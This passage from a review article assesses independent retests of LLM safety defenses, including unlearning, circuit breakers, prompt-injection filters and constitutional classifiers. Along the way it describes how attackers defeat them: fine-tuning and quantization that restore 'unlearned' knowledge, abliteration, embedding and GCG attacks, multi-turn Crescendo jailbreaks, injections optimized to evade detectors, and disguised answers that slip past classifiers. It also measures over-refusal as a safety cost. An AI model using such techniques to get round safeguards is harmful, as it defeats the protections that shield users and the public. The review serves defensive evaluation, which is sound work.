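RMU's developers never claimed that it would withstand retraining. Their threat model assumed a company that keeps the weights private and offers the model only through a service. If that company lets customers fine-tune the model, it can apply unlearning after the fine-tuning and just before deployment. Their paper states that fine-tuning after unlearning is out of scope, and it reports an experiment in which further training restored the cybersecurity knowledge. One of the WMDP researchers made the same point in a reply to Arditi and Chughtai, and wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning. The 8% therefore belongs in the separate count of attacks outside the threat model.

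The retest does refute the broader claim that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". That claim appears on *The WMDP Benchmark*, a web page from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit whose researchers led the project. Knowledge that returns after ten unrelated examples was still in the weights. The retest also supports a warning that anyone who downloads an RMU model can undo the protection with little effort.

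The optimized prompt is harder to classify, because a customer could type it into a chat window but finding it required access to the weights. It seems fair to judge the method by this kind of attack, since Li and colleagues presented their own GCG test, which needs the same access, as a sign that unlearning resists jailbreaks. The prompt reduced the method's gain to 30%. A company that keeps its weights secret would probably keep more of the gain.

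### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Other unlearning methods had the same problem as RMU. Che and colleagues, whose unlearning score appears in the first section, trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods and ran eleven attacks on each. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the model itself by altering its activations, deleting weights or training it further.

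The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best version of each method. The original model scored 70%, which is the value of U used to calculate the shares. The conversation score runs from 0 to 1, and the original model scored 0.78.

| Method | Unlearned | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Gain retained after tampering | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 7% | 0.13 |
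| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 30% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 16% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 12% | 0.71 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% | −2% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 9% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 81% | 0.12 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 15% | 0.78 |

Prompt attacks reversed fairly little of the methods' gains. Seven of the eight methods retained more than 80% of their gain against the best of these attacks, and ELM retained 70%. But Łucki and colleagues point out that the attacks were mostly off-the-shelf, and their own adapted prompt did much more damage to RMU. The prompt results probably overstate the robustness of all eight methods somewhat.

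Tampering was far more effective, even though the fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Representation rerouting, better known as a jailbreak defense, had the best unlearning score, 0.96 out of 1, but retained only 9% of its gain after tampering.

The team had little reason to exaggerate these failures, because it included Domenic Rosati, who worked on RepNoise, and Rohit Gandikota, who worked on ELM, and both methods lost nearly all their effect. The results come from a single family of models, so other models may behave differently.

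### TAR and the price of resisting retraining

Only TAR (tampering attack resistance) withstood the retraining. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues designed it for models that anyone can download (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). They assume an attacker with full access to the weights but a limited computing budget, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning.

TAR applies the idea behind adversarial training, which had held up well for image classifiers, to the model's weights. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and minimizes

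λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

In each round, training simulates several fine-tuning attacks on the current weights θ. The first term measures how much hazardous ability the attacked model regains, and the second measures how far the unattacked model has moved from its normal behavior on harmless text. The λs weight the two terms. The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. When the developers maximized the attacker's error, the defense worked for the first few steps of an attack, but then the attacker recovered quickly. Making the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text as uncertain as possible worked much better.

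They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it greatly improved resistance "while preserving benign capabilities". In the retest by Che and colleagues, the best tampering attack raised WMDP-Bio accuracy only from 28% to 36%:

(70 − 36) / (70 − 28) = 34 / 42 ≈ 81%

The safety gain narrowly held by the cut-offs used here, but the claim about utility did not. MMLU accuracy fell from 64% to 54%, and the conversation score from 0.78 to 0.12. A model that writes this badly could hardly serve as an assistant, so its resistance has little practical use.

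The two teams reached different conclusions partly because they measured utility differently. For the hazardous-knowledge version of TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues measured general ability by accuracy on MMLU, where the model only has to pick a letter. They used a conversation test for a separate version that trains the model to refuse requests. They also warn that a developer could make a model perfectly tamper-resistant but useless by overwriting its weights with noise.

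The 81% is probably too high as well. The attacks by Che and colleagues stopped after 16 steps, while the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds. Łucki and colleagues say TAR can stop some fine-tuning attacks but has no effect on others. However, tuning the method more carefully might reduce the loss of fluency. Che and colleagues partly allowed for this by also testing the developers' own public model.

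### Relearning and quantization

When a model regains knowledge after training on the forget set, it is hard to tell whether it has recovered the old knowledge or learned it again. To separate the two, Deeb and Roger (2024) split the unlearned facts into independent groups, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on others that it could not have worked out from the first. For knowledge from pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. RMU was one of the methods they tested. The result complements that of Łucki and colleagues, who used text from outside the forget set.

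Knowledge can also return without any training. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and many people use it with no intent to attack the model. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models unlearned with methods designed to protect utility retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after quantization to four bits per weight. Their explanation is that these methods change each weight only slightly, so rounding often gives the weight the same value it would have had without unlearning. The tests used news articles and books, so the percentages may not carry over to WMDP, but the results suggest a direct conflict between a low safety tax and lasting removal.

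### Benchmarks that hide the cost

The retests so far mostly attacked the safety claims. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that a harmless change to the test could reveal a large loss of utility. It took MMLU questions that an unlearned model should still be able to answer and replaced one wrong option with an irrelevant one, "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better on the altered questions, presumably because one wrong answer had become easier to rule out. After unlearning with RMU, the same change lowered overall accuracy by about 28 points, to near chance. A version with added adversarial training did even worse.

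This happens because a term associated with the forget set triggers RMU's junk activations, and the model then can't answer any question in that prompt, even an unrelated one. The one-point loss on MMLU was accurate for questions that never mention a hazardous topic, but real users often mix topics, so a nurse who asks about staff schedules during a COVID outbreak could get gibberish.

TOFU, another popular benchmark, has a similar weakness. In TOFU, a model learns about invented authors and must then forget some of them. Thaker and colleagues asked about one forgotten author and one remembered author in the same prompt. A model trained to refuse questions about the forgotten authors often refused to answer either question. Thaker and colleagues also built a filter that blocks any exchange containing a forgotten author's name. The filter scored at least 99.7% on the benchmark without changing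 the model.

In a third example, the ECO method used a classifier to detect hazardous questions on WMDP. The classifier had learned to rely on the sentence that the testing software puts before every question, which often contains the word "college" for MMLU subjects but never for WMDP. Without that sentence, its accuracy was 37%, worse than random guessing. The problem extends well beyond these cases. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate forget and retain questions.

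*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan and colleagues, October 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP. It found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstated success because it captured little of what a model writes when it answers freely. Open-ended questions showed more clearly the trade-off between removing knowledge and keeping the model useful. The paper also found that the same method could differ a lot in how well it resisted retraining on the forgotten topic and retraining on other topics, so testing only one can miss a serious weakness.

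### Newer claims of lasting protection

Outside researchers have tested some of the newer defenses for downloadable models. SEAM, from 2025, links harmful and useful abilities during training, so that anyone who retrains the model for harm also ruins its general performance. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SEAM and with the refusal version of TAR. They then attacked both without fine-tuning, mainly through abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the activation direction that leads to refusals.

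On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, abliteration raised the attack success rate from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. The same attack succeeded 85% of the time against the model with neither defense, so SEAM added little protection against it and TAR added a good deal. On a second test, the paper gives TAR's result under the full attack as 33% in one place and 77% in another, so TAR's performance there is unclear. The attack had up to 96 tries per request, each with a different edit, and counted as successful if any try worked. When limited to ten edits chosen in advance on other requests, it still reached 85% of its full success rate on average.

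Whether this refutes the original claims depends on how broadly one reads them. Tamirisa and colleagues define tampering as any attack that modifies the weights, which includes abliteration, but they add that they consider only attackers who fine-tune. Kuo and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker would try abliteration first because it takes less effort. That is a good reason to include it in future tests, but it doesn't show that SEAM fails against the retraining it was designed to resist. The success of abliteration does show that these models still had the harmful knowledge and that the defenses had mainly made it harder to reach.

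Kuo and colleagues also propose a defense, abliteration-resistant tuning, which simulates abliteration during training. They report that it lowers the success of their attacks by 10 to 20%, but this evidence comes only from the team that designed the defense.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) makes a claim much like the one made for RMU. On both Zephyr-7B and a smaller model, its method, UUE, had lower accuracy than RMU on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and slightly higher accuracy on MMLU. These are the developers' own results, and the method is too new to have much of a record. WMDP and MMLU scores also failed to reveal RMU's problems, so UUE is best treated as untested for now.

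### Filtering the training data instead

All these methods start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. A developer can instead remove hazardous text before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so that the model never learns from it. Users could still add the knowledge through fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues objected in 2024, but they would have to teach the model the subject instead of uncovering what it already knows, which should take far more data and computing.

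The best evidence for this is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data from which an automatic filter had removed text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. By the team's measure, filtering outperformed existing methods applied after pretraining by more than a factor of ten, and they found no loss in unrelated abilities. By comparison, Che and colleagues undid nearly all the methods they tested within 16 steps of further training.

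Stephen Casper worked on both studies, so the team knew how to attack its own defense. But the figures still come from that team, and repeating the full experiment would require training new models from scratch. An outside team could more easily run new attacks on the finished models.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, such as in web search results. That matters more as models use search tools more often. Filtering also can't help with models that developers have already trained, and correcting a mistake in the filter may mean repeating the most expensive part of training.

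Filtering also doesn't remove the conflict over knowledge that has both good and bad uses. A model trained on no text about dangerous viruses can't help a vaccine researcher who works on them. With unlearning, a company can keep the original model and offer it to approved users, as Li and colleagues suggest, but with filtering it would have to train a second model or add the missing knowledge later. The safety tax of filtering may be close to zero on general tests but high for people who work in the filtered field.

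## Refusal training and jailbreak defenses, 2024 to 2026

Most developers train a model to withhold dangerous knowledge rather than removing that knowledge from it. Refusal training uses examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, or gives the model a higher reward when it declines such requests. This works fairly well when people ask directly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that appears in several studies below, complied with 12% of direct requests in one test on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The usual safety tax is over-refusal, in which the model also declines harmless requests.

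A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, for example by wrapping the request in a story. Automated methods such as GCG search for a string of characters that makes the model start complying. Someone who has the model's weights can also write the first words of its answer (prefilling) or use an embedding attack. The model converts each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the attack adjusts those numbers directly, even to values that no text could produce.

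In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user of an agent, a model that uses tools such as email or a web browser. For example, an agent that obeys an instruction hidden in an email may forward the user's private files. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google report, distinguishes in-context defenses, which change the prompt, from classifiers that try to detect the attack. Developers can also train the model itself to ignore injected instructions. These defenses impose a safety tax if the agent completes fewer of its ordinary tasks.

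### How circuit breakers work

Refusal training mostly teaches a model to begin its answer with a refusal. If an attack gets past that point, the model can still write the harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed to interrupt the writing itself. Their method, representation rerouting, changes the activations that accompany harmful text, so in principle it doesn't matter which attack produced the text. Training minimizes

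a · max(0, cos(h(x_h), h′(x_h))) + b · ‖h(x_r) − h′(x_r)‖

where h and h′ are the activations at two chosen layers before and after training, x_h is harmful text, and x_r is text whose handling should stay the same. The cosine is 1 when the old and new activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the activations for harmful text until they are at right angles to the old ones, and the second holds the rest in place. During training, a falls by half while b rises from zero to the same value. When the finished model starts to write something harmful, its activations go off course and it usually produces nonsense.

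Llama-3 already refused most harmful requests, so those requests rarely produced the activations that the method needs to change. Zou and colleagues solved this by deleting the requests from the harmful training examples and keeping only the answers. Training took 20 minutes on one processor.

Zou and colleagues reported that their defense cut the average attack success rate over ten tests, one of them without any attack, from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The Llama model's conversation score fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, and its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8% to 68.3%. They called this "almost no penalty on standard capability". They also measured over-refusal, which those tests don't cover. The Llama model refused 2.2% of 500 harmless requests from real chatbot users before the defense was added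 and 6.2% after.

### Retests of circuit breakers

The models are public, so other teams could attack them directly. The table gives attack success rates for the Llama version, except possibly for the October 2025 retest, whose underlying model is unspecified.

| Attack | Date | Without circuit breakers | With them, as first reported | With them, in the retest | Within the threat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
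| Optimized embeddings | July 2024 | 100% (other models) | 9.6% | 100% | Yes |
| GCG | 2025 | 31% | 2.5% | 3% | Yes |
| A stronger version of GCG | 2025 | 53% | – | 14% | Yes |
| Conversations of several turns | July 2025 | 64.2% | – | 54.2% | No |
| Prompts found by reinforcement learning | October 2025 | – | 3.8% (average of ten tests) | 100% | Yes |

The first retest, Schwinn and Geisler's *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), came within weeks. They were suspicious of the original attack's low success rates because an attacker who can change the embeddings without limit should nearly always succeed. Athalye and colleagues had listed the failure of an attack with an unlimited budget as one of the warning signs for image classifiers. Schwinn and Geisler changed how the attack takes its steps and where it starts, which raised its success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on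 the Mistral model and from 9.6% to 51.7% on the Llama model. Sampling 20 answers per request during the attack raised both rates to 100%. The same attack succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers.

It seems fair to count embedding attacks as in scope, because the weights here were public and the original paper presented its low figures for these attacks as evidence of robustness. Zou and colleagues had called the attacks "unrealistically strong", and Schwinn and Geisler agree that they matter mainly for models with public weights.

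The measured success rate of embedding attacks depends partly on what counts as a harmful answer. Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, tried six versions of the attack and kept the most harmful result for each request. The success rate was 90% under one judge model and 29% under another, apparently because the first often counts answers as harmful when they start harmfully and then turn into nonsense. Schwinn and Geisler had used the more lenient judge, but they also read 20 of the answers and found only one that it had wrongly counted as harmful.

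Other parts of the claim replicated well. In tests by Simko and colleagues, GCG succeeded about as rarely as Zou and colleagues had reported. The Llama model scored 63.6% on MMLU with circuit breakers and 63.7% without them, and its score on school mathematics problems did not change. Simko and colleagues were promoting a rival defense, so they had no reason to exaggerate how well circuit breakers performed. RepBend, a later method built on the same idea, reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems from 75% to 49%.

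In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breakers against Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that opens with innocent questions and moves toward the forbidden topic in small steps. They made 20 automated attempts at each of ten harmful goals. Circuit breakers lowered the success rate by ten percentage points, but with so few attempts that is only about two standard errors. The model that scored the attempts also sometimes disagreed with the researchers about what counted as a success.

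To find out why the Crescendo attack works, researchers trained a classifier to recognize the activations that go with harmful text. It was 99.9% accurate on single exchanges. On five successful Crescendo conversations, it generally labeled less of the final answer as harmful when the model could see more of the earlier conversation. The circuit breaker presumably fails to trigger because the activations no longer resemble the ones it was trained to disrupt.

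Zou and colleagues said they focused on single-turn conversations, so this retest is outside their threat model. But the distinction between single-turn and multi-turn attacks isn't sharp. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted a whole conversation into one prompt, the activations were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked. They don't consider this a practical jailbreak, because the attacker would have to supply the model's side of the conversation.

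The October 2025 retest is clearly in scope because it used ordinary text to attack circuit breakers on the same benchmark that Zou and colleagues had used. Nasr and colleagues, whose study of twelve defenses appears in the first section, trained a language model to write jailbreak prompts. They gave it the methods section of the circuit breakers paper and, for each request, 32 sessions with five tries each to improve a prompt. Its reward depended on how close the target came to giving the harmful answer. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, and the success rate without circuit breakers can't be higher than that. The safety gain therefore counts as lost, while the claim of a small loss of capability held up, which is roughly the reverse of what happened to TAR in unlearning.

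These retests do not cover all of the paper's results. Zou and colleagues also reported large gains against attacks that used doctored images or tried to force agents to make harmful tool calls. Their best text results came from Cygnet, a model that combines circuit breakers with other controls and had an average attack success rate of 0.8%. Cygnet is not named in any of the four retests.

### Twelve defenses in four families

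Most of the other defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked are meant to stop prompt injection. The twelve defenses fall into four families, and the last column gives the success rate of the team's automated attacks.

| Family | Defense | What it does | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% or more |
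| Prompting | RPO | Adds a safety prompt found by optimization | 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | Reroutes activations for harmful text | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Detects injections with a small classifier | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Same | 94% |
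| Filtering | PIGuard | Same | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Google's proprietary filter | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden key after reading the text | Over 80% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Nasr and colleagues attacked most of the prompt-injection defenses with an automated search, in which a language model generates injections, gets the agent's responses and improves the best injections. They used reinforcement learning against StruQ, Data Sentinel and the two jailbreak defenses. The three trained defenses had been trained on attacks that were prepared in advance or fairly weak. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early adversarial training for image classifiers, which also failed until developers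 searched for the strongest attack at every training step.

MELON relies on an injected instruction triggering the same tool call whether or not the user's request is present. The search found injections that broke this pattern by chance, which gave the 76% attack success rate. Once the attacker had read how MELON works, it broke the pattern on purpose, and the rate rose to 95%. The 95% figure is fairer because the threat model allows the attacker to know the defense.

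PIGuard's 71% was better than the other defenses' results, but its safety tax was large. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro without any defense completed 74% of its ordinary tasks, and the search attack always succeeded. With PIGuard, the agent completed 39%. Protect AI reduced task completion just as much and stopped only a tenth of the attacks. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and PromptGuard reduced task completion by at most two points but stopped at most 6% of the attacks. AutoAttack had revealed a similar pattern among image classifiers.

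The one exception was GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47% and the agent completed slightly more tasks than before. Nasr and colleagues still conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness, and they expect a larger attack budget to defeat GPT-5 Mini too. They may be right, but the attack ran only once per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs, so the question seems open.

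Nasr and colleagues point out that the twelve percentages are not a ranking of the defenses. They kept each paper's own test where they could, so an attack on circuit breakers counts as successful if the model gives a harmful answer, while one on StruQ counts if the model prints a particular phrase. Data Sentinel's figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task. The search attack also had access to the filters' confidence scores, which an outside attacker might not have.

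The results also depend on the choice of defenses. Nasr and colleagues chose them to cover a wide range of techniques but left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injection can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. The safety gain from such designs may well be real, but it has an obvious tax, since they suit only some tasks. An agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

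### What human attackers added

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which people wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios. Participants did not know which defense was in place, if any, but they could watch the agent work and try again. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 attempts per scenario. The comparison favors the people, since hundreds could try independently. The best single participant succeeded in 75%.

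The competition also recorded how often individual submissions succeeded, which is a better measure of deterrence. In the one scenario where MELON was tested, attacks succeeded much less often with it. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, the success rate was 11.1% without MELON and 0.4% with it. The other filters did not show this effect. With Protect AI, the success rate against one model rose from 12.8% to 32.5%, probably because different people took part or they tried harder, not because the filter helped them. Such differences may also have affected MELON's result.

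### Eight defenses on two small models

An earlier retest had similar results. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) built eight defenses themselves, including filters, prompt warnings, paraphrasing untrusted text and adversarial training. They tested all eight on a Vicuna-7B agent and six on a Llama-3-8B agent, with 100 scenarios. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defense, and every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time.

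For Vicuna, ordinary injections worked 56% of the time without a defense and 12% after adversarial training. An adaptive success rate above 50% means that this defense kept less than

(56 − 50) / (56 − 12) ≈ 14%

of its gain, so it counts as lost. The Llama agent is harder to judge. Ordinary injections succeeded against it only 9% of the time even without a defense, and Zhan and colleagues did not report how the adaptive attacks did against the undefended agent. They also did not measure the effect on normal use, so their study covers only the safety half of each claim.

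The filters failed because the attack optimized the injected text both to make the agent obey and to look harmless. A specialized detector caught 61% of the ordinary injections, but only 1% of the optimized ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent. Optimization alone does not make a test adaptive, however. In the first evaluation of Gemini 2.0 defenses in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google optimized injections against the undefended model and then replayed them with each defense switched on. It labeled this test non-adaptive because such injections contain nothing meant to get past the defense.

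### Constitutional classifiers

Some developers have reported both the drawbacks of a defense and the attacks that beat it. The best-documented example is the filters Anthropic built for its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written description of what is allowed and forbidden. It reported that the system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

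A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported another round in which the company paid people to attack this kind of system. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A weakness counted as high-risk if a single method produced answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as complete as an unprotected model's. In 695,000 attempts, the attackers found 13 high-risk weaknesses. Four of those were universal jailbreaks, meaning they worked on all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours to find.

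The successful attacks were of two types. One scattered a harmful question through harmless text, so the first classifier missed it. The other had the model answer in disguised language that looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. Both types made the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another.

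Cunningham and colleagues closed the second gap with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. To run it less often, they put a linear probe in front of it. The probe takes a weighted sum of activations Claude already produces, so it adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then used a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the answer. Zou and colleagues had tried a similar monitor in their circuit breakers paper. It reduced attacks nearly as much as rerouting did, but only against attackers who didn't know it was there.

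| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer read together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a large one | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and plausible. The headline drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, overstates the improvement, because the team's own rebuilt version of the first design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

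The evidence for greater robustness is even weaker. Testers found one high-risk weakness in the final system in 198,000 attempts and about 1,736 hours of work. At the first design's rate, that many attempts would yield 3.7 weaknesses on average, and would yield one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Testers found no universal jailbreak, but the paid program had also found none in 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system, and outside experts later found one with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this later jailbreak in a footnote. They also thank the British and American government AI institutes and the nonprofit FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but do not give separate results for the final one. This report counts the final system as untested, although its developers attacked it far more thoroughly than most.

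An overall refusal rate of one in 2,000 requests could still mean frequent refusals for a chemist or virologist, because the classifiers cover only a few weapons-related topics and most users never ask about anything close to them. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the ordinary classifiers did, but they give no refusal rate for scientists.

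### Prompt injection in late 2026

By the fall of 2026, the best models were much harder to trick. Less than 1% of the injections collected in a large public competition worked on some recent Gemini and Claude models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, examined whether the problem was therefore solved. The team built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make an agent call a tool unrelated to the user's request, for example to log a health reading during a tutoring task. The call is harmless, so the test measures whether the model follows a stranger's instructions, not whether it recognizes danger.

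Sixteen AI agents in eight teams worked on each injection, sharing notes and a leaderboard, with at most 320 attempts in all. The table shows the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed, so higher is safer.

| Target | Least capable attacker, 150 attempts | Most capable attacker, 150 attempts | Most capable attacker, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
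| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

Three of the seven models resisted most attacks when the attackers ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash and had a small budget. When the attackers ran on Gemini 4 Argon, only Gemini 4 Argon still resisted most attacks. The method and the number of attempts were the same, so a robustness figure can go out of date just because attackers get access to a better model.

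These figures may overstate the risk to users of the Gemini models. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the extra defenses that Google places around the models, and a model that obeys a harmless instruction might still refuse a harmful one. They also did not measure whether greater resistance made the models less useful, so their results don't show whether the more resistant models have a low safety tax.

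These results are hard to compare with earlier retests because few teams release their attacks, mostly for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, with its outside defenses on, in the 80 AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had used. The one reproducible open-source attack that Kurakin's team found broke 2 scenarios, and a version of the team's own attack broke 6 within 25 attempts. A year earlier, the search by Nasr and colleagues had broken undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of its scenarios, typically after 13 attempts. The newer system looks more robust, but without the older attack, nobody outside the original team can check how much of the difference comes from the defense and how much from a weaker attack.

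## Retests of the utility cost and of the scoring, 2025 to 2026

Some claims fail even without a stronger attack, because the developers measured the loss of utility too narrowly or scored the results incorrectly. This had already happened in unlearning, where changing one answer option revealed a loss that the standard test had missed. In 2025 and 2026, several teams found similar problems with safety training and jailbreak defenses for language models.

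### What refusal training costs a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers often train a model to reason and then train it to refuse harmful requests. Huang and colleagues measured how this safety training affects reasoning. They trained three public reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all built on the same chat model, on 1,000 safety examples each. One set, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. The other, a sample of SafeChain, contains long chains of thought. The team then tested the models on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and counted their harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

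| Model | Safety training | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | – | 40.4% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | None | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SafeChain | 54.5% | 42.1% |
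| LIMO-32B | None | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| LIMO-32B | DirectRefusal | 34.8% | 1.2% |
| LIMO-32B | SafeChain | 41.4% | 30.5% |

DirectRefusal made the models much safer, but s1.1 and LIMO lost more accuracy than they had gained from reasoning training. The s1.1 model was also given two math tests, and its average over all three tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% after ten minutes of safety training, below the original chat model's 40.8%. One likely reason for the drop is that the training examples taught the model to produce short reasoning for every prompt.

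Training on SafeChain reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less. LIMO lost eight points on GPQA and became no safer. The DeepSeek model lost only one point, or two questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger DeepSeek model generated SafeChain's examples, so their style was familiar.

These results contradict SafeChain's claim that its data does not harm reasoning, but they do not come from an exact replication, since the sample contained only plainly harmful requests. Huang and colleagues also did not report over-refusal. A model that gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of harmful questions may also be refusing many harmless ones.

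### Two remedies from 2026

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) based a remedy on the remark about familiar style. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, they argue that safety training damages reasoning because another model wrote the examples. Their method, DGR, has the model rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words, then trains it on the rewrites. If a rewrite is too long or comments on the task instead of doing it, DGR keeps the original.

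They tested DGR on s1.1-7B, which averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before any safety training:

| Safety dataset | Reasoning after ordinary training | Reasoning after DGR | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |

Safety scores stayed within about three points of those from ordinary training. DGR therefore reduces the tax, as the paper says, but even the best result is nine points below the untreated model. The four tests were GPQA, two sets of math problems and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Xie and colleagues did not test coding, open-ended writing or over-refusal. Tiansheng Huang worked on both the DGR paper and the one that measured the tax, so the DGR paper is not an independent check of the earlier result either.

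Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, make a stronger claim, that their method is "effectively eliminating the safety tax". It trains the model by reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning tasks together. At each step it calculates one gradient for safety, gₛ, and one for reasoning, gᵣ. If the two conflict, it replaces the safety gradient with

g̃ₛ = gₛ − [ min(0, gₛ · gᵣ) / ‖gᵣ‖² ] · gᵣ

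This removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning. When gₛ · gᵣ is zero or positive, the two gradients don't conflict and the safety update stays the same. The paper proves that a small enough step of this kind does not lower performance on the reasoning tasks, and that larger steps leave an error that grows with the square of the step size. The proof covers only the abilities that the reasoning gradient measures, here math, coding and questions from several academic fields.

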